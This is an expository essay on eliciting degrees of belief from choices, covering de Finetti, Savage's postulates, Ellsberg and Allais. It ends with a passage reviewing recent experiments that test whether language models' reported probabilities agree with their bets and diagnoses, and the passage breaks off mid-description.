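Suppose the example subject holds investments that will leave him with $40,000 if E happens and $10,000 if it doesn't. His credence in E is still 0.70. With a square-root utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to him at $40,000 as at $10,000. He considers a very small ticket on E, with price x and payout S. He would gain S − x when a dollar is worth 1 unit to him, or lose x when a dollar is worth 2, so he is indifferent when

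0.70 × 1 × (S − x) = 0.30 × 2 × x.

This gives x / S = 0.70 / 1.30, or about 0.54. Reducing the stake further doesn't move the price towards 0.70, because the distortion comes from his investments, not the ticket.

This man buys and sells a tiny ticket on E at the same price, 0.54, unlike the loss-averse man, who also buys at 0.54 but reveals his loss aversion by selling at a different price. He prices the ticket on not-E at 0.46, so his two prices add up to 1 and no opponent can make a sure profit from him. He meets every condition in de Finetti's definition, but 0.54 is still wrong by 0.16 as a measure of his degree of belief in E.

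Buying insurance has the same effect in the other direction. Someone who will have $10,000 if his house burns down and $40,000 if it doesn't, and who thinks the chance of a fire is 1%, will pay nearly two cents for a ticket that returns a dollar after a fire. An observer who took the price as his credence would conclude that he thinks the chance is nearly 2%.

Replacing the bets with another method does not help. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), a companion paper by Kadane and Winkler, finds that a person's other stakes can also affect the answers they give with lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event occurs. The investor still answers 0.54 when tiny quadratic penalties are used. Neth's comparison with lottery tickets gives the same number, since the investor is indifferent between a dollar if E happens and a dollar if one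 of 54 tickets out of 100 wins.

Kadane and Winkler propose an "extended hypothesis of rigidity", which requires both small payoffs and that the subject's fortune, leaving aside the observer's payments, be independent of the event. Minor dependence causes only a small error. If the investor had $10,500 when E happened and $10,000 when it didn't, his price would be 0.69, close to his credence of 0.70. An observer who knew that a dollar was worth half as much to him if E happened could also correct the larger error. His price of 0.54 corresponds to odds of 7 to 6, and doubling them gives 7 to 3, which is a credence of 0.70. But this correction requires knowing something about his utilities, which the small stakes were supposed to make unnecessary.

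The extra condition resembles Ramsey's ethical neutrality but is more demanding. Ramsey's observer needs only one event that makes no difference to the subject, whereas the small-stakes method requires the subject to have no other stake in any event for which the observer wants to know the subject's credence. That excludes a farmer's opinion about rain and an investor's opinion about her own company, although such people often know the most.

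## Savage's axioms: comparing bets with the same prizes

De Finetti inferred a subject's credence from the price of one bet, so anything else that affected the price distorted the result. Leonard Savage instead asked the subject to choose between two bets that offer the same prizes on different events. Savage (1972) says in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, that a passage of de Finetti's suggested the method to him.

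Savage imagines a man who has just taken two eggs, one brown and one white, from his icebox. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. Without the replacements, he would already have a stake in whether the eggs are good, because they are his breakfast.

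Savage did not want to measure belief by asking how likely something seems, because he doubted that the answer had much to do with how a person acts. Observing real choices takes effort, though, and one choice can affect the next. Suppose a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. If he chooses the swim, we can no longer find out how he ranked the other two, because he would now be choosing between them after a swim. Savage's colleague W. Allen Wallis proposed that the man rank all three, after which we draw two at random and give him the one he ranked higher. He then has no reason to misreport his ranking. Savage thought that asking what one would do was enough to check the consistency of one's own decisions.

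### States, consequences and acts

Savage describes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an *event* is a set of states. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person deciding, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, you are finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it.

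| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

If you don't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelette. A plan with several steps, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast", counts as one act.

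Savage counts any assignment of consequences to states as an act, even if nobody could carry it out. One impossible act gives you a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. A *constant act* has the same consequence in every state. Savage defines preferring one consequence to another as preferring the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second.

### The seven postulates

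Savage wanted the postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He called them crude and shallow as predictions of behavior, though useful in some settings.

P1 requires the subject to rank all acts. Given any two, he must prefer one or be indifferent, and his preferences must not run in a circle. A man who would rather swim than shower, rather shower than have a beer, and rather have a beer than swim violates P1. The Stanford music students who chose among records also violated it. Savage wrote that such a circle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences.

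Under P2, if two acts have the same consequence whenever some event fails to occur, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared consequence is. Suppose you prefer a trip to the beach tomorrow to a trip to the museum, and you will stay at home if it rains. You then learn that if it rains you will go to the cinema instead. You violate P2 if this makes you switch to the museum. Savage arrived at P2 through the *sure-thing principle*, which he illustrated with a businessman considering whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing who will win.

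P3 requires that learning of an event never changes which of two consequences the subject prefers, unless he regards the event as virtually impossible. Savage considers a man who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic, but not both. He prefers the suit, but he would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would be far from water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are the consequences, he violates P3. Savage replies that these are acts, and that the consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim.

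P4 requires that a subject's choice of which event to stake a prize on stay the same when the prize changes. A man who picks the brown egg for a dollar and the white egg for a penny violates it. Savage admitted that someone might do this because a penny was not worth the trouble of thinking. Ramsey had made the same complaint about small stakes. Savage dealt with the problem by assuming, as an idealization, that thinking takes no effort.

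P5 requires only that the subject prefer some consequence to some other. Neth's Zen monk, who is indifferent to everything, violates it.

P6 requires that if the subject prefers one act to another, he can split the world into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on any one of them, to anything at all, leaves his preference unchanged. Someone who prefers $100 to $50, but would give up the extra $50 to avoid any chance of death, however small, violates P6. Savage thought nobody who would cross the street to greet a friend has such preferences. A subject also violates P6 if he recognises only six possibilities, the faces of a fair die. He prefers $100 on "one or two" to $100 on "one", but adding even one more face, such as three, to the second bet makes it as good as the first.

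P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Under P7, if the subject likes every possible consequence of an act at least as much as some alternative, he must like the act at least as much as that alternative. Suppose a ticket will pay a whole number of dollars, always more than ten and with no upper limit. Someone who would rather have any of its prizes than $10, but prefers $10 to the ticket, violates P7.

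Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that the seven postulates together imply that utility is bounded. The square root of a sum of money can grow without limit, so the example subject can satisfy all seven only if the prizes are bounded. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, avoid the question by considering only acts with finitely many consequences, for which the first six postulates are enough.

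### From an order to a number

Savage defines "E is more probable than F" to mean that the subject would rather have a prize depend on E than on F. P4 ensures that the answer is the same for every prize. If the subject maximises expected utility, with A the better prize and B the worse, he prefers A on E when

credence in E × u(A) + (1 − credence in E) × u(B) > credence in F × u(A) + (1 − credence in F) × u(B),

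which simplifies to

(credence in E − credence in F) × [u(A) − u(B)] > 0.

The difference in utility is positive, so it can't affect which bet the subject prefers. All the observer needs to know about the subject's utilities is which prize he prefers.

P2 then makes the order behave like an order of probabilities. Suppose the subject would rather have $100 on E than on F, and D is an event that overlaps neither. If we change both bets so that they also pay $100 if D happens, P2 implies that his preference stays the same. So if E is more probable than F, "E or D" is more probable than "F or D".

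To get a number, the observer compares E with events made from coin tosses. Three tosses of a coin have eight possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose the example subject is indifferent between $100 on any one of these sequences and $100 on any other, which means he thinks them equally likely. He prefers $100 on E to $100 on any five of the eight sequences, but prefers $100 on any six of them to $100 on E. His credence in E is therefore between 5/8 and 6/8, and more tosses would narrow the range.

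| Tosses | Possible sequences | He prefers E to a bet on | He prefers to E a bet on | Credence in E lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0.625 and 0.750 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 12 | 0.688 and 0.750 |
| 7 | 128 | 89 | 90 | 0.695 and 0.703 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 716 | 717 | 0.699 and 0.700 |

The observer can reach the last row in ten questions by starting with half of the sequences and halving the remaining range of numbers each time. The woman with credence 0.49 in E quotes the same ticket prices as the example subject, but they answer the first question differently. She prefers $100 on four of the eight sequences to $100 on E, and the example subject has the opposite preference.

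The coin doesn't have to be fair, because Savage proves that his postulates let the subject divide the possibilities into any number n of pieces so nearly equal that no r of them are together more likely than any r + 1. The observer can then count pieces as in Neth's construction. If k is the largest number of pieces that are together no more likely than E, the subject's credence in E lies between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. With a thousand pieces, that interval is 0.003 wide.

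The fine division is the most demanding part. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events, unless the subject regards them as virtually impossible. The second says that if an improvement throughout some event reverses a preference, the same improvement on some part of that event would leave the subject exactly indifferent. A subject who recognises only the six faces of a fair die, and cares only whether he wins or loses, satisfies both conditions. The observer takes a small event as a unit and counts how many separate events, each as likely as that one, fit into E.

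Ramsey measured value before belief, and Savage reversed the order. Once the observer knows that the subject's credence in E is 0.7, the observer can infer from the subject's price of $49 for the $100 ticket on E that $49 has utility 0.7, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1.

### Many credences for the same choices

By Savage's theorem, a subject who satisfies the postulates chooses as if he had one particular credence in each event and maximised expected utility. The credences are unique, but only if we assume that each consequence is worth the same in every state.

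Compare the example subject with the man who needs money for heating and has credence 0.50 in E, a freezing winter. An act that gives the example subject a prize of utility x if E happens and y if it doesn't has expected utility

0.70x + 0.30y.

For the second man, every prize is worth 7/3 as much if E happens, so the same act has expected utility

0.50 × (7/3)x + 0.50y = (5/3) × (0.70x + 0.30y).

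This is always 5/3 times the example subject's figure, so the two men rank all such acts in the same order. Comparisons with coin sequences don't distinguish them either. For the second man, $100 on E is worth about 11.7, which falls between $100 on five of the eight sequences (about 10.4) and $100 on six of them (12.5), so the observer again concludes that his credence in E is between 5/8 and 6/8.

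The number 0.50 is not special. For any credence q between 0 and 1, there is a possible subject with credence q in E who makes all of the example subject's choices. For him, prizes must be worth

0.70 × (1 − q) / (0.30 × q)

times as much if E happens. With a credence of 0.10, they must be worth 21 times as much.

Both men satisfy all seven postulates over a limited range of prizes. P3 excludes a man whose order of preference reverses when E happens, such as the buyer of the bathing suit. P4 excludes a man for whom E makes $100 more valuable but doesn't change the value of smaller prizes. Neither postulate excludes a man for whom E multiplies the value of everything by the same number, such as the subject for whom money was worth 1.5 times as much if a coin landed heads.

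Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane say in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the probability is unique only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant. Suppose a trader values every dollar equally, whatever the exchange rate, and has credence 0.70 that the pound will be worth $1 next year and 0.30 that it will be worth $1.50. An observer who offers her prizes in dollars finds a credence of 0.70. An observer who offers prizes in pounds treats £1 as the constant. To the trader, a bet that pays £1 in the first case is worth 0.70 × $1 = $0.70, and a bet that pays £1 in the second is worth 0.30 × $1.50 = $0.45, so this observer finds a credence of 0.70/1.15, or about 0.61. Both observers use Savage's method correctly, and the trader's choices don't show which currency has the constant value.

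Dreze (2015), in *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences*, argues that when the value of a prize depends on the state, only the product of the state's probability and the scale of utility in that state matters to the decision. Savage's comparison removes only the part of the utility that is the same in every state.

Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987). He described a man who loves his wife and thinks she has an even chance of surviving a dangerous operation she must have. Given a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a fair coin lands heads, the man may well prefer the first, because the money would mean little to him if she died. By Savage's definition, he then thinks her survival more probable than heads. If money would keep half its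 value for him after her death, the comparison with coin sequences gives a credence of 2/3 in her survival. If money would be worthless to him then, the method treats her death as virtually impossible.

Savage replied that the difficulty was real. He saw his theory as a framework into which he hoped to fit many decisions, even if that meant straining ordinary language. He said, for example, that he would not mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. On this view, we should describe a consequence so completely that the state cannot change its value, as he did with the picnic.

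For the husband, this means replacing "$100" with two consequences, "$100 and my wife alive" and "$100 and my wife dead". But Savage's theory needs preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including the act that gives the husband "$100 and my wife alive" if she dies. It's hard to say what he would prefer when one of the options is impossible. Without such acts, the observer can't compare the value of money to him if she lives with its value if she dies.

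How much this matters depends on what a credence is. Neth distinguishes constructivists, who think a person's credences are only a way of describing her preferences, from realists, who think credences are something more and that preferences are evidence of them. Savage was a constructivist. On his view, we can adopt the convention that prizes have constant value and say that the husband's credence is 2/3. A realist will say that this is the wrong answer because the husband believes the chance is even, and no choice between acts could settle the dispute.

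Other evidence could separate credences from utilities. Schervish and colleagues prove that an observer can find a unique utility for each prize in each state, without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state, if the subject also ranks imaginary acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. Suppose we ask the man who needs heating money to imagine a lottery that puts him in a freezing winter and gives him a chance of $100. He finds a 3/7 chance as good as a mild winter with $100 for certain. Winning nothing has utility 0 for him in either winter, so $100 must be worth 7/3 as much to him in a freezing winter as in a mild one (3/7 × 7/3 = 1). The observer can then correct the credence from 0.70 to 0.50. Nobody can run the lottery, so the observer must rely on what the man says he would prefer. Elliott's adjusted prizes also depend on answers of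 this kind.

Savage knew of a related problem with "small worlds," descriptions that keep a decision manageable by leaving out most of what is uncertain. The consequences in a small world are themselves gambles in a larger one. He pointed out that a gift of a thousand dollars is a sort of lottery ticket, because what becomes of the recipient is uncertain. The probability of an event can then differ between the small world and the large one. Schervish and colleagues show that this is another case of two equivalent descriptions that treat different acts as constant.

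### Choices that no credence fits

In the cases above, too many credences fit the subject's choices, but Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described choices that no credences fit. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and choose between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
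| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Write r, b and y for their credences in the three colours, and measure utility so that nothing is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1. Preferring A to B requires

r > b.

Preferring D to C requires

b + y > r + y,

and so b > r, which contradicts the first. We did not need to assume that r is 1/3, or anything about the shape of the utility curve.

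If we let the value of money depend on the colour, we would multiply each credence by the value of $100 in that state and reach the same contradiction. The choices violate P2 directly, because a yellow ball pays the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D.

The usual explanation is that people avoid bets whose chances they don't know. The chance of winning is exactly 1/3 with A and exactly 2/3 with D, while B and C depend on the unknown mixture. In the theory of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), a subject has a range of probabilities and values each bet by whichever of them is worst for that bet. If black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 0, while C is worth 1/3 and D is worth 2/3. This fits both choices, but the subject has no single credence in black to measure.

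Another explanation is that subjects suspect the experimenter. Someone offered A or B may think the experimenter put in few black balls to make B a bad bet, and someone offered C or D may think there are few yellow ones. Ramsey warned that offering someone a bet can change their opinion. If that happened here, each choice could be consistent with the subject's credences at the time.

An observer who uses coin sequences can check for this behaviour by measuring both an event and its opposite. Suppose a subject finds $100 on E as good as $100 on 9 of 16 sequences, and $100 on not-E as good as $100 on 3 of 16. The two values add up to 0.75, so the method has not measured a credence. If the observer had asked only about E, he would have recorded 0.56 without noticing the problem.

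### Savage's defence

Common preferences in Maurice Allais's choice problems also violate P2. Savage discusses a version with smaller prizes and presents the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

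Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. He then laid the gambles out as in the table. If one of the tickets from 12 to 100 comes up, it doesn't matter which gamble he took in either pair. If one of the first eleven comes up, choosing between Gambles 1 and 2 is the same as choosing between Gambles 3 and 4. So he asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

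Savage compares this to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to him. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, so adding it would be a mistake.

Someone might answer that drawing ticket 1 is worse with Gamble 2 than with Gamble 4, because the holder of Gamble 2 gave up a certain fortune. If so, the two "$0" outcomes are different consequences, and the choices don't violate P2. Savage had already considered this kind of redescription, using the example of a flier who risks his life in a stunt. The stunt makes sense if the flier needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. But an observer who is free to redescribe consequences can explain any choice, and Savage saw no firm rule for when to stop.

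He also accepted that some people might still hold such preferences after thorough deliberation, and wrote that they must then abandon the principle or modify it. The defence is therefore about how a person should choose after thinking it over. It doesn't help an observer who must infer people's beliefs only from the choices they actually make.

Ellsberg's choices are the more serious problem for that observer. Allais's gambles involve three different prizes, and a subject can make the popular choices and still compare same-prize bets consistently. The man who squares his chances does both, and the coin sequences give his credence correctly. Ellsberg's bets all have the same two prizes, so someone who makes the popular choices there makes inconsistent comparisons of the kind Savage's method depends on.

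### Known chances as a yardstick

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963), in "A Definition of Subjective Probability", shortened the measurement by adding lotteries whose chances the subject knows. They distinguish a roulette wheel, which has known chances, from a horse race, which does not. An act gives the subject a roulette ticket for each possible result of the race. The observer looks for the roulette chance of $100 that the subject finds as good as $100 if E happens, and takes that chance as the subject's credence in E. For the example subject, it is 70%. The observer doesn't need to divide the world into ever finer events, so the method works even if the race has only two horses.

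The observer must assume that the subject accepts the stated chances as his own credences. Mosteller and Nogee made this assumption with their poker dice, and the Stanford group found it unsafe even for a coin.

Anscombe and Aumann also require the subject to treat mixtures consistently. If he prefers one act to another, he must prefer a known chance of the first to the same chance of the second, when he gets the same third act otherwise. Allais's choices violate this condition, and so do Ellsberg's. In Ellsberg's case, suppose a second urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A subject finds $100 on red as good as $100 on black, but prefers a known 50% chance of $100 to either.

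If a fair coin decides which colour he bets on, he has a known 50% chance of $100, because whatever ball he draws, the chance that the coin has picked its colour is one half. But a toss between two equally good bets must be as good as either of them, so each bet on the urn must be as good as the known chance. This argument assumes that it makes no difference whether the coin is tossed before or after the draw. Anscombe and Aumann make this assumption, but someone who dislikes unknown chances may reject it.

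Their last assumption is that the subject ranks roulette tickets the same way whichever horse wins. This again allows the value of every prize to change by the same factor. For the man who needs heating money, the known chances give the same wrong credence of 0.70 as the coin sequences, because he would spend the roulette winnings in the same two winters.

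## Experiments that set language models' bets against their reported probabilities

Savage doubted that asking people how likely an event is reveals much about how they will act. This is easy to check with a language model, a program that writes replies to written prompts. An experimenter can ask for a probability in one conversation, offer a bet on the same event in another, and repeat both as often as needed. The model starts each conversation afresh, so one answer cannot influence the other, as it could if a person gave both. The number that the model gives when asked is its *reported probability*. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether this number behaves like a credence by comparing it with the model's choices.

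### Bets that go the wrong way

The simplest comparison checks only whether a model bets in the direction its stated beliefs imply. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* and found that models' actions and beliefs often disagree. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), summarising their result, notes that good calibration does not guarantee agreement. (A model is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that researchers have found such contradictions in bets on prediction markets, decisions to use a software tool, and replies to users who challenge an answer.

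Checking only whether a model bets on the side its reported probability favors is a coarse test, but caution cannot explain a failure. Suppose a market charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if E happens, and 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone with credence 0.70 in E expects to gain 10 cents on average from the ticket on E and to lose 10 cents on average from the ticket on not-E. A cautious person may buy neither. But someone who values each extra dollar no more than the last will not buy the ticket on not-E unless he enjoys long shots or has some other stake in E, like the investor who priced a small ticket on not-E at 46 cents. If a model reports 0.70 and bets against E, the most natural conclusion is that it did not base the bet on a probability of 0.70.

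A model can also err by acting too readily. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could answer a question or abstain, with stated penalties for wrong answers. Their reported confidence often predicted whether they were right. Yet they kept answering even when the penalty was so high that they would have done much better by abstaining on questions where their confidence was low. This is harder to interpret than a bet in the wrong direction, because a model that valued answering highly, regardless of the stated penalties, would do the same.

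### One threshold in eight wordings

To say that a choice contradicts a probability, an observer usually needs a *decision threshold*, the credence above which acting has the higher expected utility. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues fixed the threshold by stating the costs of both possible mistakes. If a model has credence p in an event, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and holding back has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. These are equal when

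p = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 500, the threshold is 100/600, or one in six. The researchers wrote eight versions of each decision that share a threshold. At one in six, they are:

| Version | What the model chooses between |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 600, or hold |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 to cover a loss of 600, or go uninsured |
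| Betting | Stake 100 to win 500, or decline |
| Trading | Pay 100 for a contract with a profit of 500, or pass |
| Contingency fee | Take 600 only if the event occurs, or a flat 100 |
| Holding out | Wait for a sale at 600 that depends on the event, or sell now for 100 |
| Ratio of losses | Act or hold, where a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm |
| Ratio of rewards | Act or hold, where acting rightly earns five times as much as holding rightly |

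The researchers took 200 cases from 20 public datasets and described each one in prose. In one case, a student has passed none of his courses, and the models estimate the probability that he drops out. The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times, with no mention of any decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the same evidence with one of the eight decisions and asked for a probability and a choice together. They ran every case with every decision at five thresholds between 0.09 and 0.91, twice each, which made 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting a model.

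The six models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When they had to answer immediately, the larger models contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer almost as often as the smaller ones. Reasoning first helped three of the models, which then contradicted themselves in 5% to 8% of choices. The other three still did so in 15% to 50%.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers measured this variation and removed it before calculating how far mentioning payoffs shifted the reported probabilities. The remaining shift was 0.16 to 0.24 when the models answered immediately. In Ramsey's complaint about bets, a stranger's eagerness to bet carries evidence, but these payoffs carried none about the student, so a coherent subject would have had no reason to change its probabilities.

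The eight versions share a threshold only for someone who values every unit of money equally. The example subject, starting with nothing, would prefer the contingent $600 to the flat $100 only if his credence were above 0.41, since 0.41 × √600 is about √100. If he owned $600 and stood to lose all of it, he would buy the insurance if his credence were above 0.09. So he would turn down the contingent $600 with a credence of 0.30 and buy the insurance with a credence of 0.12. The researchers would count both choices as errors, although he followed his credence each time.

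Some of the recorded errors could therefore reflect caution, particularly when the models answered immediately, because most of those prompts did not tell them to maximise expected value. The prompts that asked for reasoning did include that instruction, so the smaller models' errors there look like failures to follow it.

### What training changed

Yamin and colleagues next trained the models on worked answers. Each answer gave the model's own averaged probability for the case and the choice with the lowest expected cost at that probability, but not the actual outcome. A model that estimated a student's chance of dropping out at 10% learned to keep reporting 10% and to choose accordingly, even if the student did drop out. Some models learned to give the answer alone, and others to write out the calculation first.

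The researchers kept five datasets and two of the eight versions out of each round of training to test whether the models had learned a rule or only a format. Models trained to give the answer alone made fewer contradictory choices in every comparison, and for five of the six models the error on unfamiliar datasets was within 0.03 of the error on familiar ones. Unfamiliar versions were harder, and when training left out both versions of one type, such as betting and trading, between 16% and 43% of choices on those versions still contradicted the stated probability.

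Training with written calculations brought the error below 2% for the three stronger models on versions they had seen. But on types of payoff left out of training, three models did worse than they had when prompted to reason before training.

The reported probabilities also became steadier. After training on short answers, payoffs shifted them by only 0.02 to 0.12. But the pattern reversed, with new versions of the decision adding at most 0.02 to the shift and new subject matter making it two to three times as large.

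The researchers also tried replacing one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how long the paperwork takes. If either cost is missing, no probability settles the choice, and the right response is to give the probability and decline to decide. When untrained models answered immediately, they identified what was missing in only 11% to 43% of cases, compared with 85% to 99.7% after training. The best results overall came from pairing two trained models, one to check that both costs were present and one to make the decision.

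After this training, agreement between a model's reported probabilities and its choices is weaker evidence about what it believed beforehand, because the researchers taught it to compute its choices from those probabilities. The results show that training can strengthen the link between report and choice, but not whether the untrained model's reports were its credences.

### Two tests that need no utility function

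A model may not adopt the utilities stated in a prompt. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a further study by Yamin's group, models tended to revert to their own preferences when users specified others. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues tested reported probabilities without assuming any particular utilities.

They considered a wide class of near-rational subjects, who choose how often to take each action so as to maximise expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those frequencies. The penalty allows for random mistakes or a habitual pull towards some default. Two conditions hold for every subject in this class, whatever their utilities.

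One requirement is that a reported probability be *sufficient*, meaning that once the observer knows it, the subject's action should give no further information about what is true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of an illness, and 30 of them have it. The reports are perfectly calibrated. But suppose the model also diagnosed the illness in 20 of the patients, and 12 of those 20 had it, compared with 18 of the other 80. The model then used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its reports.

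The condition can be tested without knowing the subject's utilities, because each action has the same expected utility for all patients to whom the subject assigns the same credence. The subject must then be equally likely to diagnose each of them, and any variation in the diagnoses is due to chance and unrelated to who is sick. The argument also covers subjects who are averse to losses or who distort probabilities, as long as the value they place on each action depends only on their credence.

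The test requires that utility depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If a model also valued diagnosing older patients more highly, for instance, and older patients were more often ill, its diagnoses would predict illness for a reason unrelated to its credence. No observer could distinguish this preference from a belief that older patients are more at risk. Yamin and colleagues chose to count anything that predicts the outcome as belief.

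The other condition is that choices must be *monotone*. As the reported probability rises, the subject must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. With two actions, this means diagnosing more often. Yamin and colleagues allowed a third action, declining to diagnose, whose rank an observer cannot know in advance. They divided the reports into five groups from low to high and searched for relative values of the three actions that would make the average relative value of the chosen actions rise from each group to the next. If no values work, no subject in the class could have held the reported probabilities and made those choices.

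The study used four medical tasks. One covered structural heart disease, using heart-recording data, and another covered diabetes, using an American health survey. The other two covered fever and colic in children, using probability models built by a pediatrics expert. For each task, the researchers drew 200 patient descriptions and gave each to the models five times, asking for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations. The models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two reasoning-effort settings.

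All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the illness, first from the report alone and then from the report and the diagnosis. The table gives the average reduction in squared prediction error from adding the diagnosis, and the average monotonicity margin, which is the smallest rise between neighbouring groups under the most favourable values. A negative margin indicates a violation.

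| Model | Reduction in error from adding the diagnosis | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are uncertain enough to be consistent with no reduction. Diabetes contributed most to Llama's figure, with its diagnoses reducing the error there by about 30%. Adjusting the reported probabilities to match the actual frequencies of illness did not remove the dependence, so poor calibration was not the cause.

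Choices followed the reports more reliably. In nine of the sixteen combinations the shift was clearly monotone, and in six the data were consistent with no shift at some step. Only Llama on fever clearly violated monotonicity. On infant crying, Llama had both the largest monotonicity margin of all sixteen and the largest failure of sufficiency. Its diagnoses moved with its reports but also depended on much that the reports left out.

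Yamin and colleagues also told the models that each probability would be scored by its squared error, the penalty de Finetti had preferred to bets. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the ordinary question, but Llama's changed by about 0.22. A stated score may not motivate a model as money motivates a person, so steady answers show only that the wording made little difference.

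In a separate check, the models gave probabilities for an illness with and without a further fact about the patient. The probability without the fact should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of the fact, weighted by how likely each value is. All the models deviated from this rule, usually by much more than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies did. Models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this check.

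The sufficiency test needs the true outcomes, so an observer cannot apply it to a one-off event or to a question that nobody has settled. Failing the test also does not prove that a model is concealing knowledge, because the models reported in one conversation and chose in another, and their answers to the ordinary question varied by about 0.10 between attempts. If a model reaches a slightly different credence each time it reasons, its diagnosis will carry information that is missing from its report in the other conversation, even if each answer faithfully expresses the credence behind it.

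Yamin and colleagues show that a subject who passes both tests behaves exactly like some near-rational subject who holds the reported probabilities as credences. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the report than to confirming it, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated liar could pass.

Even a subject who isn't lying can pass with the wrong numbers. Suppose the example subject always reports the square of his credence, so he says 0.49 when his credence in E is 0.70. His reports lose no information about his credence, because anyone can recover it by taking the square root, and they rise whenever it rises, so he passes both tests. Without assumptions about utility, the observer can check what information the reports contain and how they are ordered, but not whether 0.49 should have been 0.70.

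### Sixteen answers from one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's reported probability as one piece of evidence among many. They ask whether an observer can predict everything the model says and does about each case from a single hidden number, read as the model's degree of belief. They leave open whether a model that passes this test has beliefs in the philosophical sense.

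The experiment used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model decides whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, based on a profile that includes age, weight and smoking. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to the enemy side, and judges whether a given player is one of them. In the third, it reads the materials from a social science survey experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

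For each case, a model gave sixteen answers in separate conversations. Three reported a likelihood, one as a numerical probability, one as a choice among five ranges of probability, and one as a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were decisions between two options. One of these came without guidance, and the other twelve formed four triplets, each expressing a single threshold in three ways.

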